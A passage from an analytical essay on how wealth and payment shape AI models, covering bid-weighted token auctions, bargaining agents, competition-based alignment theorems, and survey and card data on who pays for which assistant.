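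A developer makes a great many decisions, which helps Hicks's argument that gains even out, but it may ask the same users the same question every time. In the earlier language example, 5 million speakers outbid 40 million, and unless something changes they will do so again for later models. Bar-Gill argues that winning can also make people richer, and so more likely to win again, which would make the problem worse. Some decisions will favour poorer users. Providing help with claiming benefits probably does, as improving bus services does. But the developer has no reason to expect these decisions to make up for the rest.

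### The company's answer

A company can reply that it is not a government. Liscow wrote about things governments allocate, and he based his standard of fairness partly on the legitimacy of courts and agencies. A city owes something to all its residents, but few people think a restaurant wrongs the poor by choosing its menu to suit its customers. Users can also leave, and someone who gets a free assistant designed for lawyers is usually better off than someone who gets no assistant.

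This is a good answer to the complaint that a company must treat everyone equally. It doesn't help a developer who says that its model is aligned with what people in general want, because the restaurant makes no such claim about its menu. It also doesn't cover people who never chose to deal with the company, such as the former partner whom a refusal rule protects from being tracked.

The company can add that paying users make cheap or free access possible for others. In the earlier example of a $20 plan, the company earned $17 a month from the lawyer and lost $2 on the student. If a feature for lawyers attracted 1,000 more of them, the extra $17,000 a month could cover free access for another 8,500 students. That would be actual compensation, and it could reach people in other countries without any government's help.

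This defence works only if the company spends the revenue from richer customers on free access. It has a commercial reason to do so while free users may later become customers, but no law requires it to continue after that, and it could pay the money to shareholders instead. The effect on free users also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose a student values free access at $19 a month, and the company builds a feature for lawyers instead of something worth $3 a month to her. She is $16 a month better off if the company would otherwise have closed the free version, but $3 a month worse off if it would have kept the free version anyway.

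## Auctions, bargaining agents and competition among providers

A developer who adds up payments still makes every decision about the model. Other proposals would leave more of these decisions to a market. Advertisers could bid for influence over the words a model writes, AI agents could bargain with each other on people's behalf, or rival companies could compete until their models serve users well. Some people still count for more than others under each proposal, though not always because they have more money.

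### Bidding for words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction for advertising built around this step. Each advertiser submits a single number as its bid and a model that writes the kind of ad it wants. The auction mixes the models' probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids, and draws the next token from the mixture.

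Suppose an airline's model would write "flight" next with probability 0.8 and "beach" with probability 0.2, while a resort's model has 0.2 for "flight" and 0.8 for "beach". The airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1. The linear rule averages the probabilities in proportion to the bids:

P(flight) = (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65

That leaves 0.35 for "beach". The log-linear rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives

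flight: 0.8^(3/4) × 0.2^(1/4) ≈ 0.566

beach: 0.2^(3/4) × 0.8^(1/4) ≈ 0.283

It then scales these up to add to 1, so "flight" gets about 0.67 and "beach" about 0.33.

Dütting and colleagues chose the two rules because each gives the same result as a way of training a model. The linear rule matches retraining one model on all the advertisers' example texts, with each advertiser's texts weighted in proportion to its bid. The log-linear rule matches preference training on an average of the advertisers' reward functions, also weighted in proportion to their bids. This is close to training on willingness to pay, where a user who would pay ten times as much has ten times the influence.

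Advertisers usually pay less than they bid. The random draw can be treated as a number between 0 and 1, and the auction writes "flight" if the number is below P(flight). If the number is 0.5, "flight" appears, but any bid of at least 1 would have been enough, so the airline pays 1 instead of the 3 it bid. If the number is 0.1, "flight" would have appeared even if the airline had bid nothing, so it pays nothing. If the number is 0.7, "beach" appears and the airline pays nothing. On average, the airline pays about 0.38 per token and the resort about 0.07. The idea comes from second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

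This payment rule requires that a higher bid always bring the result closer to what the bidder wants. The linear rule guarantees this, but the log-linear rule doesn't. Under the log-linear rule, two bidders who both want a certain token half of the time can end up with it 56% of the time.

A second-price rule changes what bidders pay, but not how much influence they have. Dütting and colleagues contrast their auction with methods for dividing a public budget, which count every participant equally, "whereas the weights of our participants are determined by their bids".

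Weighting by willingness to pay is mostly harmless for advertisements. An airline bids according to the profit it expects, so the auction is close to what Liscow calls a neutral policy. The wealth of the advertisers' customers can still affect the bids. A resort that earns $500 from each booking can outbid a hostel that earns $5, even if the hostel's ad would bring in 50 times as many bookings.

The person who reads the result doesn't bid, which matters more as the auctions move from ad space into answers. Dütting and colleagues mention follow-up work in which advertisers bid to appear in an AI-written summary or to have an ad blended into the answer to a question. They also note that their method could combine models for purposes other than advertising. If users bid over how a shared model answers medical questions, their bids, and therefore their influence on the answers, would depend on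 their wealth.

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a modified version of Google's Bard model. In one test, an invented airline and an invented resort bid on a joint ad for Hawaii. Under the linear rule, the resort appeared in the ad when its bid was a quarter of the total, but under the log-linear rule it didn't appear until its bid was half. When two competing hotels bid against each other, nearly every ad named only one of them. At almost equal bids, the linear rule sometimes spliced their names into "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel". These are single samples, but they suggest that a share of the probability for each word doesn't translate into the same share of the finished text, so a bidder who puts up a quarter of the money may get nothing she wanted.

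### Paying to keep reports honest

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply payments to training itself in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. They imagine groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a single model. Each group reports how many members it has and how much they value different answers. The provider then trains the model to maximize the total value to all members, while keeping it close to the starting model.

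If groups can report their preferences for free, they have a reason to exaggerate. A hospital that mildly dislikes one kind of answer can report that it hates it, to pull the model towards the answers it prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that, in most circumstances, some lie of this sort benefits the group that tells it. They propose charging each group for the value that the others lose because of its report, which is known as a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. Under their assumptions, each group then does best by reporting honestly.

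This scheme bases weights on the number of members, not on bids, and puts everyone's ratings on the same scale. It seems to allow payments without wealth weighting, but it depends on Sun and colleagues' assumption that utility is quasi-linear.

Suppose a richer clinic has 10 doctors, a poorer clinic has 40, and each doctor gains one point from the model that her clinic prefers. The provider charges each clinic $100 for every point that the other loses because of its report. If both report honestly, the poorer clinic gets its model by 40 points to 10. The richer clinic could win by claiming to have 50 doctors, but it would have to pay $4,000 for the 40 points that the poorer clinic loses. If each of its doctors values a point at $100, winning is worth only $1,000 to the clinic, so it tells the truth. If they value a point at $500 because they have more money, winning is worth $5,000 and the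 clinic gains by lying.

In general, if a point is worth five times the standard price to a clinic, the clinic does best by claiming five times as many doctors as it has. The reported numbers would then measure willingness to pay, and the payments would bring back the weighting that the headcount seemed to avoid. A provider could prevent this by counting the doctors itself.

### A price for driving down your street

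In his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier wants people to settle more of their conflicts directly, with AI agents bargaining for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, so governments make rules instead. A delivery driver, for example, can't negotiate with every household on the way.

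Krier expects agents to make such bargaining almost free. In his main example, a family has a child with asthma, and the family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays or takes the other route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop their prices to zero and clear the way.

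He prefers this to a ban because a ban doesn't distinguish trivial harms from intolerable ones, or essential trips from frivolous ones. Following Hayek, he argues that no planner knows which household has a child with asthma or which trip is urgent. When he lived in London, his neighbourhood closed its roads to most cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With bargaining agents, a taxi driver could have paid to drive through.

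Bargaining also has the advantage that the people who lose out get paid, which doesn't happen when a developer adds up the dollars people are willing to pay. In Krier's example, if a billionaire wanted to close a public beach for a party, his agent would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

Krier accepts that "wealth influences willingness to pay", and so influences the deals people reach. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. The result also depends on who holds the right to begin with, which Krier calls a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

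Suppose it costs $3 for a truck to avoid a street, and its fumes do equal harm to a family with $20,000 on one street and a family with $200,000 on another. Under logarithmic utility, if the poorer family would accept $1 to put up with the fumes, the richer family would want $10.

| | Poorer family's street | Richer family's street |
|---|---|---|
| Families have a right to clean air | Truck drives through and pays the family $1 to $3 | Truck goes around |
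| Truck has a right to drive through | Truck drives through and pays nothing | Family pays the truck $3 to $10 to go around |

The poorer family breathes the fumes either way, but it is paid for them only if it holds the right to clean air. The right matters even more when the harm is severe, because even a very poor family that holds it can refuse every offer. Without the right, the family would have to buy clean air and couldn't pay more than it has.

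Krier argues that agents would also help poorer people to organise. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, agents for 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price within moments. This would help large, scattered groups against small, organised ones, but it wouldn't raise the price that each resident would accept. Suppose 10,000 residents with $20,000 each would accept $100, and 2,000 residents of a richer district with $200,000 each would accept $1,000 for the same harm. The factory can pay the poorer district $1 million or the richer one $2 million. Choosing the poorer district saves it $1 million but pollutes the air of five times as many people. Those residents would judge themselves no worse off after the payments, but they would accept so little only because they are poor.

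One of Krier's safeguards could give richer people even more influence. He worries that a homeowner might demand an absurd sum to allow a new building nearby, and suggests that people pay a regular tax on whatever price they name. Suppose the tax is 2% a year and two neighbours, one earning $200,000 and the other $20,000, each honestly want $400,000 to put up with the building. Each would owe $8,000 a year, which is 4% of the richer neighbour's income and 40% of the poorer one's. The poorer neighbour couldn't afford to hold out for $400,000, so she would have to name a lower price than she really wants.

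Krier wants to settle some matters by means other than price. He would have the state forbid catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens, decide some community questions by equal votes, and subsidise agents for people who can't afford them.

### When one side has the better agent

Even if people start with fair rights, the outcome of a deal depends on who negotiates it. Krier plays this down, noting that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog replied that a world of contracts for everything might favour people with better agents, who would be the rich. The reader added that AI agents may differ in intelligence much more than people do.

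In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over real belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, which the owners then exchanged. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, and nobody knew this at first.

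VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports Anthropic's finding that the stronger model, Opus, earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. That is 11 or 12% of the average deal, which was worth about $21.50. The 69 participants were all Anthropic employees trading cheap goods, and the models were assigned at random. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a better agent, which would favor richer people only if better agents cost more. Participants didn't clearly notice when they had the weaker model, so they might not know to switch to a better one.

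Other experiments have found smaller or less consistent advantages. In the simulated consumer market of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid strong sellers roughly 2% more than buyers with strong agents did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining and measured the total value of a deal separately from how the two sides split it. The most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible value, and the least capable 91.0%. The split depended more on which company had made the model and on how patient each side was. Some expensive models also bargained slowly. After an adjustment for delay, the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 79.3% of the possible value, while Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models in the study, achieved only 50.8%.

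The finding about patience applies to Krier's farmer. If he needs money this week, he can't hold out for a better offer, so he may do worse than the factory even if both have the same agent.

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) found in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* that an agent may not need an expensive model to defend its money. In each of 1,049 negotiations between fifteen agents, one agent held $100 with instructions to keep it, and another tried to talk it into paying. Differences between the agents holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much they gave away, while differences between the agents asking for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

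The agents that lost least were those that refused the opening request. Sadab and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to imitate two agents that never lost money, and its losses fell from 95% of the $100 to 1%. Training can also increase losses. A model trained on persuasive conversations with almost no refusals went from giving away 12% to giving away 84%. So an agent offered for free could protect a poor person's money well if its provider trained it to. But refusing is enough only when there is nothing to gain from a deal. A buyer whose agent refuses every opening offer may avoid a bad price but not get what she needs.

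In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to search and make contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices less transparent. Another of Krier's readers gives the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to tailor that employers have trouble finding the right people. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question.

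### Competition between providers who want something else

Krier relies on competition to keep the agents serving their users' interests. He expects people to abandon an agent that serves them badly, because switching will be very easy. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result without assuming that any provider wants what its users want.

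In their model, a user has to choose an action, and the AI models have information that would help her choose. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does. The providers first fix how their models will answer. The user then sees how the models behave and makes the best use of them she can. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria, where no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

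Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's own. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, and ε is a small error. The utilities all lie between 0 and 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition is that the user's utility lies in or near that hull.

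Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are two companies, and each wants the patient to get better but adds a bonus of 0.2 to its utility if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their utilities adds 0.1 to both drugs, so subtracting 0.1 gives exactly the doctor's utility, even though neither company has that utility itself.

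If one company's model won the doctor's business while recommending that company's drug too often, the other company could offer an honest model. The doctor would switch, and would prescribe the second company's drug whenever it was better. The general proof works the same way. If the user were doing much worse than she would with an aligned model, any provider could win her over by offering one. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so the switch can't raise any weighted average of the providers' utilities. One of those averages matches the user's utility to within ε, so the switch can't raise her utility by more than 2ε.

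Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- The user consults every model before she acts. If an aligned model could have led her to her best action, she ends up within 2ε of what she would have achieved with it.
- The user reports her beliefs honestly but doesn't always choose the best action. An aligned model then only has to teach her roughly how good each action is. Her own mistakes weaken the guarantee, and it holds when her information and the models' information overlap enough that having one makes the other less useful.
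- The user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might before signing a contract. She again ends up within 2ε, whatever an aligned model could have taught her.

Competition cancels out biases that differ between providers, but not a bias they share. Suppose the best treatment is sometimes exercise, which neither drug company sells. In every average of the companies' utilities, at least one drug then scores at least 0.1 higher than exercise. The best constant leaves an error of 0.05, so under the guarantee the doctor could do 0.1 worse than with an aligned model. Similarly, if every provider earns more when people spend longer with its assistant, no average of the providers' utilities will remove that bias.

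The experiments mostly test whether the condition holds. In one, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent the providers. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. For people's average ratings of films, the improvement was about 71%. On opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine models matched individual respondents better than any one model did. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and much of the benefit came from adding a second provider.

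The ethics and film results probably overstate how well the theory would hold for real companies. Rewording a prompt produces scattered errors that tend to cancel, whereas companies that make money in the same way may all err in the same direction. The theorems also require the user to judge well which model serves her best, and the people with the weaker agent in Project Deal showed little sign of doing so.

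### Many users who share a model

The first paper covers only the case of one user, or many who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. It compares personalised models, which can treat each user differently, with anonymous ones, which follow the same policy for everyone. A model that anyone can download is anonymous in this sense, and so is any shared behaviour that a company can't or won't vary between users.

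Personalised models need only what Collina and colleagues call weak market alignment. Each provider's utility must be a sum of parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. Providers can then compete for each user separately, and the argument about the doctor applies to each user.

With anonymous models, the same condition can leave everyone badly off. Suppose Ana and Ben are each looking for the one good supplier among 100. Choosing that supplier is worth 1 to each of them, choosing nobody is worth 0.05, and choosing wrongly is worth 0. Two providers know which supplier is good. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if Ana chooses correctly and 0.75 if Ben chooses nobody, perhaps because it competes with Ben's firm. Provider 2 gains 0.25 if Ben chooses correctly and 0.75 if Ana chooses nobody.

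If the models are personalised, Provider 1 can tell Ana, Provider 2 can tell Ben, and each user gets 1. If the models are anonymous, a provider has to tell both or neither. It would get 0.25 for telling them and 0.75 for staying silent, so neither provider has a reason to tell them, and Ana and Ben each get 0.05.

Anonymous models therefore need strong market alignment, which requires each provider's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities. A provider then gains almost nothing from keeping someone ignorant. This condition is harder to satisfy than the weak one. When Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the error was 30 to 40% larger for the strong condition. Strong alignment is also more easily lost when new users join. In one of their examples, a provider tells its only user everything, and her utility is 1. When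 a second user joins whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the first user's utility drops to two thirds because both see the same model. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

### Users who bring in little money

These theorems don't involve anyone paying for a model. Each provider cares about what users do and gives each user a weight, λ, for how much it values the result. Collina and colleagues don't say that λ depends on revenue, but a company that wants revenue would give more weight to users who spend more.

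For personalised models, if the condition holds exactly, the size of λ makes no difference as long as it is above zero. A provider deciding how to treat a student compares only what it would gain from her under each policy. Even a small gain is worth having, so the theorem's guarantee is as strong for her as for a lawyer who spends a hundred times more. This proposal separates influence from money more than any other in this section.

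The promise weakens quickly when the condition holds only approximately. Let ε_P be the error in treating a provider's utility as a sum over users, and w the weight of that provider's part in the user's own utility. The guarantee then falls by

2 × ε_P × w / λ

for each provider whose part counts. With one such provider, w = 1 and ε_P = 0.01, a user whose λ is 0.5 could lose 0.04. A user whose λ is 0.01 could lose 2, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem promises her nothing. A provider with millions of users can hardly give any one of them much weight, which means that the error has to be tiny compared with what that one person is worth to it. The model also leaves out the cost of personalising. A company that earns ten cents a month from a student won't spend a dollar adapting a model to her.

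Weights matter more when the model is anonymous. If no single policy suits everybody, a provider can have its model begin by asking each user what kind of person she is, and then answer accordingly. That uses up one round of conversation. Let Δ be the most that any user could lose by giving up that round. Even if strong market alignment holds exactly, a user's guarantee falls by

Δ × (total weight of all other users) / (her own weight)

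Suppose every provider serves five lawyers with a weight of 10 each and five students with a weight of 1 each, and that Δ is 0.01. A lawyer could then lose at most 0.045 and a student at most 0.54. Actual losses may be smaller, but the protection is twelve times weaker for the student.

The experiments don't show how this would work with real revenue, because Collina and colleagues gave every demographic group equal weight in the providers' utilities. In one of the two surveys, people earning over $100,000 were the hardest income group to match, but that result is about how closely the models resembled people's opinions, not which customers' money the companies wanted. The theorems also assume that every user matters to at least one provider, which leaves out people who never use a model but suffer from what it does for others.

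Competition can still help a group that would lose if a single developer chose whom to serve by adding up dollars. In the earlier language example, a developer with one team would work for the 5 million speakers who outbid 40 million others. A second company could profit from serving the 40 million if the work cost less than the $40 million they would pay. Those speakers would then only have to cover the cost instead of outbidding the smaller group. But if a language has a million speakers who could each pay $1, and the work costs $5 million, no company will do it for profit, however many compete.

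## Who pays for AI assistants and how payment shapes them

Few Americans pay for an AI assistant themselves. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records covering 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9% paid at least one of four large providers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) in April 2026. Nearly all of them had plans costing $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

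A flat price keeps the influence of income fairly small. A subscriber who earns $300,000 pays the same $20 a month as one who earns $30,000, so income affects revenue only through the share of each group that subscribes. The average person in the higher bracket therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as the average person in the lower one. If both wanted the plan equally and paid what it was worth to them, the richer person would count at least four times as much, assuming logarithmic utility.

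Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports a similar pattern in other card data. In early 2026, about 5% of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for an AI service, compared with about 2.4% in the lowest income group. The gap grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year, but the share of payers roughly doubled in every group, so the richest group remained a little over twice as likely to pay as the poorest. The data leave out plans that employers pay for, which may go mostly to people with better-paid jobs.

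### Why estimates of the number of payers differ

*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 4.5% for the share of US consumers with a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Moore works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and used data from the research company YipitData.

Four months of growth explain much of the difference. The share in the same YipitData panel was 2.1% a year earlier, according to *a16z深度报告*, an article by 赵 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. With steady growth, it would have been about 3.5% in April, leaving only 0.6 points unexplained.

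Some of the remaining difference may come from how each source finds subscriptions. Egan and colleagues searched card transaction descriptions for the providers. In those descriptions, a plan bought through a phone's app store may look like a payment to the store. YipitData uses emailed receipts, which show both direct and app-store subscriptions. People who let a company read their receipts may also differ from other consumers.

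The share of people who pay also depends on the period measured. YipitData's *42.9% of Speechify Subscribers Also Paid an AI Assistant* finds that 9.6% of its panel paid for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity at some point in the 12 months to August 2026. Many people evidently subscribe for a few months and stop. Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* gives a much higher figure of 22% for mid-2026, but its survey asked people in homes with internet access whether they used a paid version, and some had one through an employer.

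### A few people do much of the spending

Moore found that the top 10% of spenders account for roughly half of what US consumers spend on AI products. 赵 gives more detail from the same data. The top 1% of payers account for 19.5% of the spending, while the bottom half account for 16.6%. The average payer in the top 1% therefore spends

(19.5 / 1) / (16.6 / 50) ≈ 59

times as much as the average payer in the bottom half. In dollars, that is $903 a month against about $15. A company that followed revenue from these customers would give one person in the top group as much weight as 59 people in the bottom half, and people who pay nothing would have no weight at all.

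The concentration seems to be growing. 凤凰网's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026), another Chinese report on the a16z data, says the top 1% raised their spending by 80% in 18 months, while the median payer's spending hardly rose and is now $25 a month. Stripe's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* describes an even faster rise among customers of Link, the company's digital wallet. The top 10% of AI spenders on Link went from $183 a month in December 2025 to $359 in March 2026, though they may not have been the same people in both months.

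These figures are compatible with the finding by Egan and colleagues that nearly everyone has a cheap plan. That study counted subscribers to four providers, whereas the a16z data cover dozens of companies, including ones that sell video generators and automation tools. A person can spend $903 a month by buying many products or by paying for heavy use.

According to 赵, the biggest spenders buy tools for automating tasks, building software and producing videos and designs. This suggests that many of them use AI for work, so the 59 shouldn't be read as a measure of wealth. A freelance video editor with an income of $60,000 might spend $900 a month because the tools bring in $2,000, which is neutral spending in Liscow's terms.

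The a16z figures don't include the top spenders' incomes, so they can't separate the two explanations. But YipitData found that 42.9% of subscribers to Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, also paid for an AI assistant, about four and a half times the share in the whole panel. The card data show a much smaller difference between income groups. A habit of buying software, or a need for it, may therefore be a better predictor than income of who pays, although people who buy a lot of software may also have more money.

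### Which households use which assistant

Epoch AI, a research group, measured use instead of payment. In three rounds in March and April 2026, it surveyed roughly 5,000 US adults with the polling company Ipsos, asking which assistants they had used in the past week. It then compared the answers with household income.

| Assistant | Users from households under $50,000 | Users from households with $100,000 or more | How likely richer people are to use it, relative to poorer people |
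|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6% | 80% | 6 times |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% | 2.1 times |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% | 1.4 times |
| Grok | 22% | 56% | 1.2 times |
| Meta AI | 32% | 37% | 0.5 times |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% | |

(The last column divides each group's share of an assistant's users by its share of all adults, then compares the two results.)

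The Claude row is based on only 201 users, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by sampling error. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the share of Claude users with household incomes of $100,000 or more is 75% to 84%.

虎嗅网's *用什么AI暴露了你的阶层* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, argues that companies' pricing and distribution sort people by income more than people's own tastes do. People have to look for Claude, sign up and accept tight limits on free use, while Meta AI appears inside Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already open every day. The article also raises the possibility of a loop in which better tools make richer users more productive, similar to the one Bar-Gill describes for government policy.

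Price can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT has a large free version and its users are still richer than average. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* found that 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 had used AI in the two months before June 2025, and that the share rose with income. The share was 66.7% among employed people and 44.1% among unemployed people, so some of the difference by income may come from having a job in which AI is useful.

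A similar split appears between countries. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, concluded in *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) that Claude's users are concentrated in the countries where willingness to pay is highest, while Gemini grows where new users are cheapest to attract. ChatGPT has many users in both rich and emerging markets. 虎嗅网 notes that the main assistants in China are mostly free, so people there differ more in whether they use AI than in which assistant they use.

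### Counting by person, by use and by dollar

How much ChatGPT's users matter relative to Claude's depends on the measure. Ipsos (2026) found in the first round of the survey that 31% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude. Moore compares visits and app users. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) compares spending, using Consumer Edge's card data, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives the share of US businesses that pay OpenAI and the share that pay Anthropic.

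| What is counted | ChatGPT or OpenAI, for every 1 for Claude or Anthropic |
|---|---|
| US adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | about 10 |
| Monthly users on phones, August 2026 | 14 |
| Website visits, August 2026 | 6 |
| US consumers who pay, April 2026 | about 5 |
| US consumer spending, March 2026 | a little over 2 |
| US businesses that pay, August 2026 | 0.9 |

The comparison is rough because the rows cover different months and slightly different groups of people, but it still shows how much weighting people by their spending can change the result. ChatGPT has ten times as many users as Claude but only about twice the consumer spending. The average weekly user of Claude therefore brings in roughly five times as much consumer revenue as the average weekly user of ChatGPT. A larger share of Claude's users pay, and those who pay spend more, an average of $63 in March compared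 with $22 for OpenAI's customers.

Weighting people by hours of use doesn't give everyone an equal say either. In the earlier example, a company that did this would give the hobby programmer 45 times as much weight as the lawyer.

### Price tiers and new products

Payment most obviously shapes which version of an assistant each person gets. 虎嗅网 reported in June 2026 that Claude's free version did not include advanced features such as the coding tool Claude Code. A better plan is mostly a private purchase, so this effect of wealth is fairly harmless.

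But expensive plans also change which customers matter to the company. 赵 reports that 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers have its Max plan, which starts at $100 a month, while 1.3% of Google's and 1.1% of ChatGPT's have similarly priced plans. If Claude's Max customers all paid $100 and its other customers paid $20, Max customers would supply 28% of its subscription revenue, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT by the same calculation. Anthropic therefore has more reason than OpenAI to build what its highest-paying customers want.

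The companies' new products fit this explanation. Over six months, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released 127 products and features between them, according to 赵. Almost all of Anthropic's, such as Claude Design, Code Review and Claude Science, were for professionals. Google favoured tools for making music, images and video, while OpenAI released products for businesses as well as tools for health, personal finance and job hunting.

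The releases are documented, but we can only infer that payment influenced them. The causation could also run the other way, since a company that is good at coding tools will attract programmers who pay a lot for them. Probably both happen, and in either case a company's engineers can't work on everything.

### Training data and tests

The highest-paying customers often have the least direct influence on training data. Egan and colleagues write that AI companies generally don't train models on business customers' data, and suggest that consumer subscriptions may therefore be especially important for improving future models. If so, a bank that pays millions of dollars a year may contribute no conversations to training, while a student on a $20 plan does contribute some.

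How much influence this gives the student is less clear. A developer that drew conversations at random would weight people by use, meaning how much they write. But a developer could also select conversations about coding because programmers are good customers, which would again weight people by how much they spend. Egan and colleagues don't examine how companies choose the conversations they train on.

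What people would pay for can also influence AI assistants through the tests that developers use to judge their models. OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark, for example, has more tasks for the activities that Americans said they would pay more for. This is an inference, but the benchmark could plausibly change a model's behaviour if the company uses the scores to decide what to improve next.

### Business customers

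Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, but that Anthropic gets only about 20% of its revenue from consumers.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). These five may provide more of Anthropic's revenue than all of its individual subscribers together. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users.

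The filing lists Anthropic's reliance on a few large customers as a business risk. Anthropic presumably listens when a customer that supplies 5% of its revenue asks for a change, but the revenue figures don't show what such customers have asked for or received. Suppose a large software company wants a model that finishes long coding tasks without stopping to ask questions. Anthropic could provide that as a setting for this customer without affecting anyone else. If it instead trained the model to work this way for everyone, the model would also stop asking beginners questions that would have helped them.

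Business demand only partly reflects the wealth of the people a business serves. A company that runs a helpline for poor tenants may pay for better answers to their questions, and if it pays because those answers lower its costs, the payment is neutral in Liscow's sense. But a private bank, whose customers are wealthy, can afford to pay more for a polite and accurate assistant than a charity can, even if the charity's clients need accuracy more.

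Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to resist customers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty could cover people who pay nothing, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should get. Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Enforcing the rules conflicts with earning money, at least for those customers.

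### When advertisers pay

OpenAI now earns money from people who don't subscribe. ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's August announcement, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, ads were available in 83 countries and ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

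In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate was $2 billion before the holiday period, and the $3 billion figure followed the Cyber Monday sales, so the increase may not last.

OpenAI says advertising helps keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. The free version benefits people who can't afford a subscription. But $3 billion a year in advertising revenue spread over a billion users is $3 each. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as advertising earns from 80 average users.

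Advertising doesn't give those users equal weight either. Advertisers pay for a chance to sell something, so they will pay more to reach people with money to spend. This gives the company a reason to prefer richer users even when the assistant is free. OpenAI's announcement mentions people who come to ChatGPT while planning a renovation or looking for a job. A builder might earn $10,000 from the renovator, while the job seeker may have little to spend.

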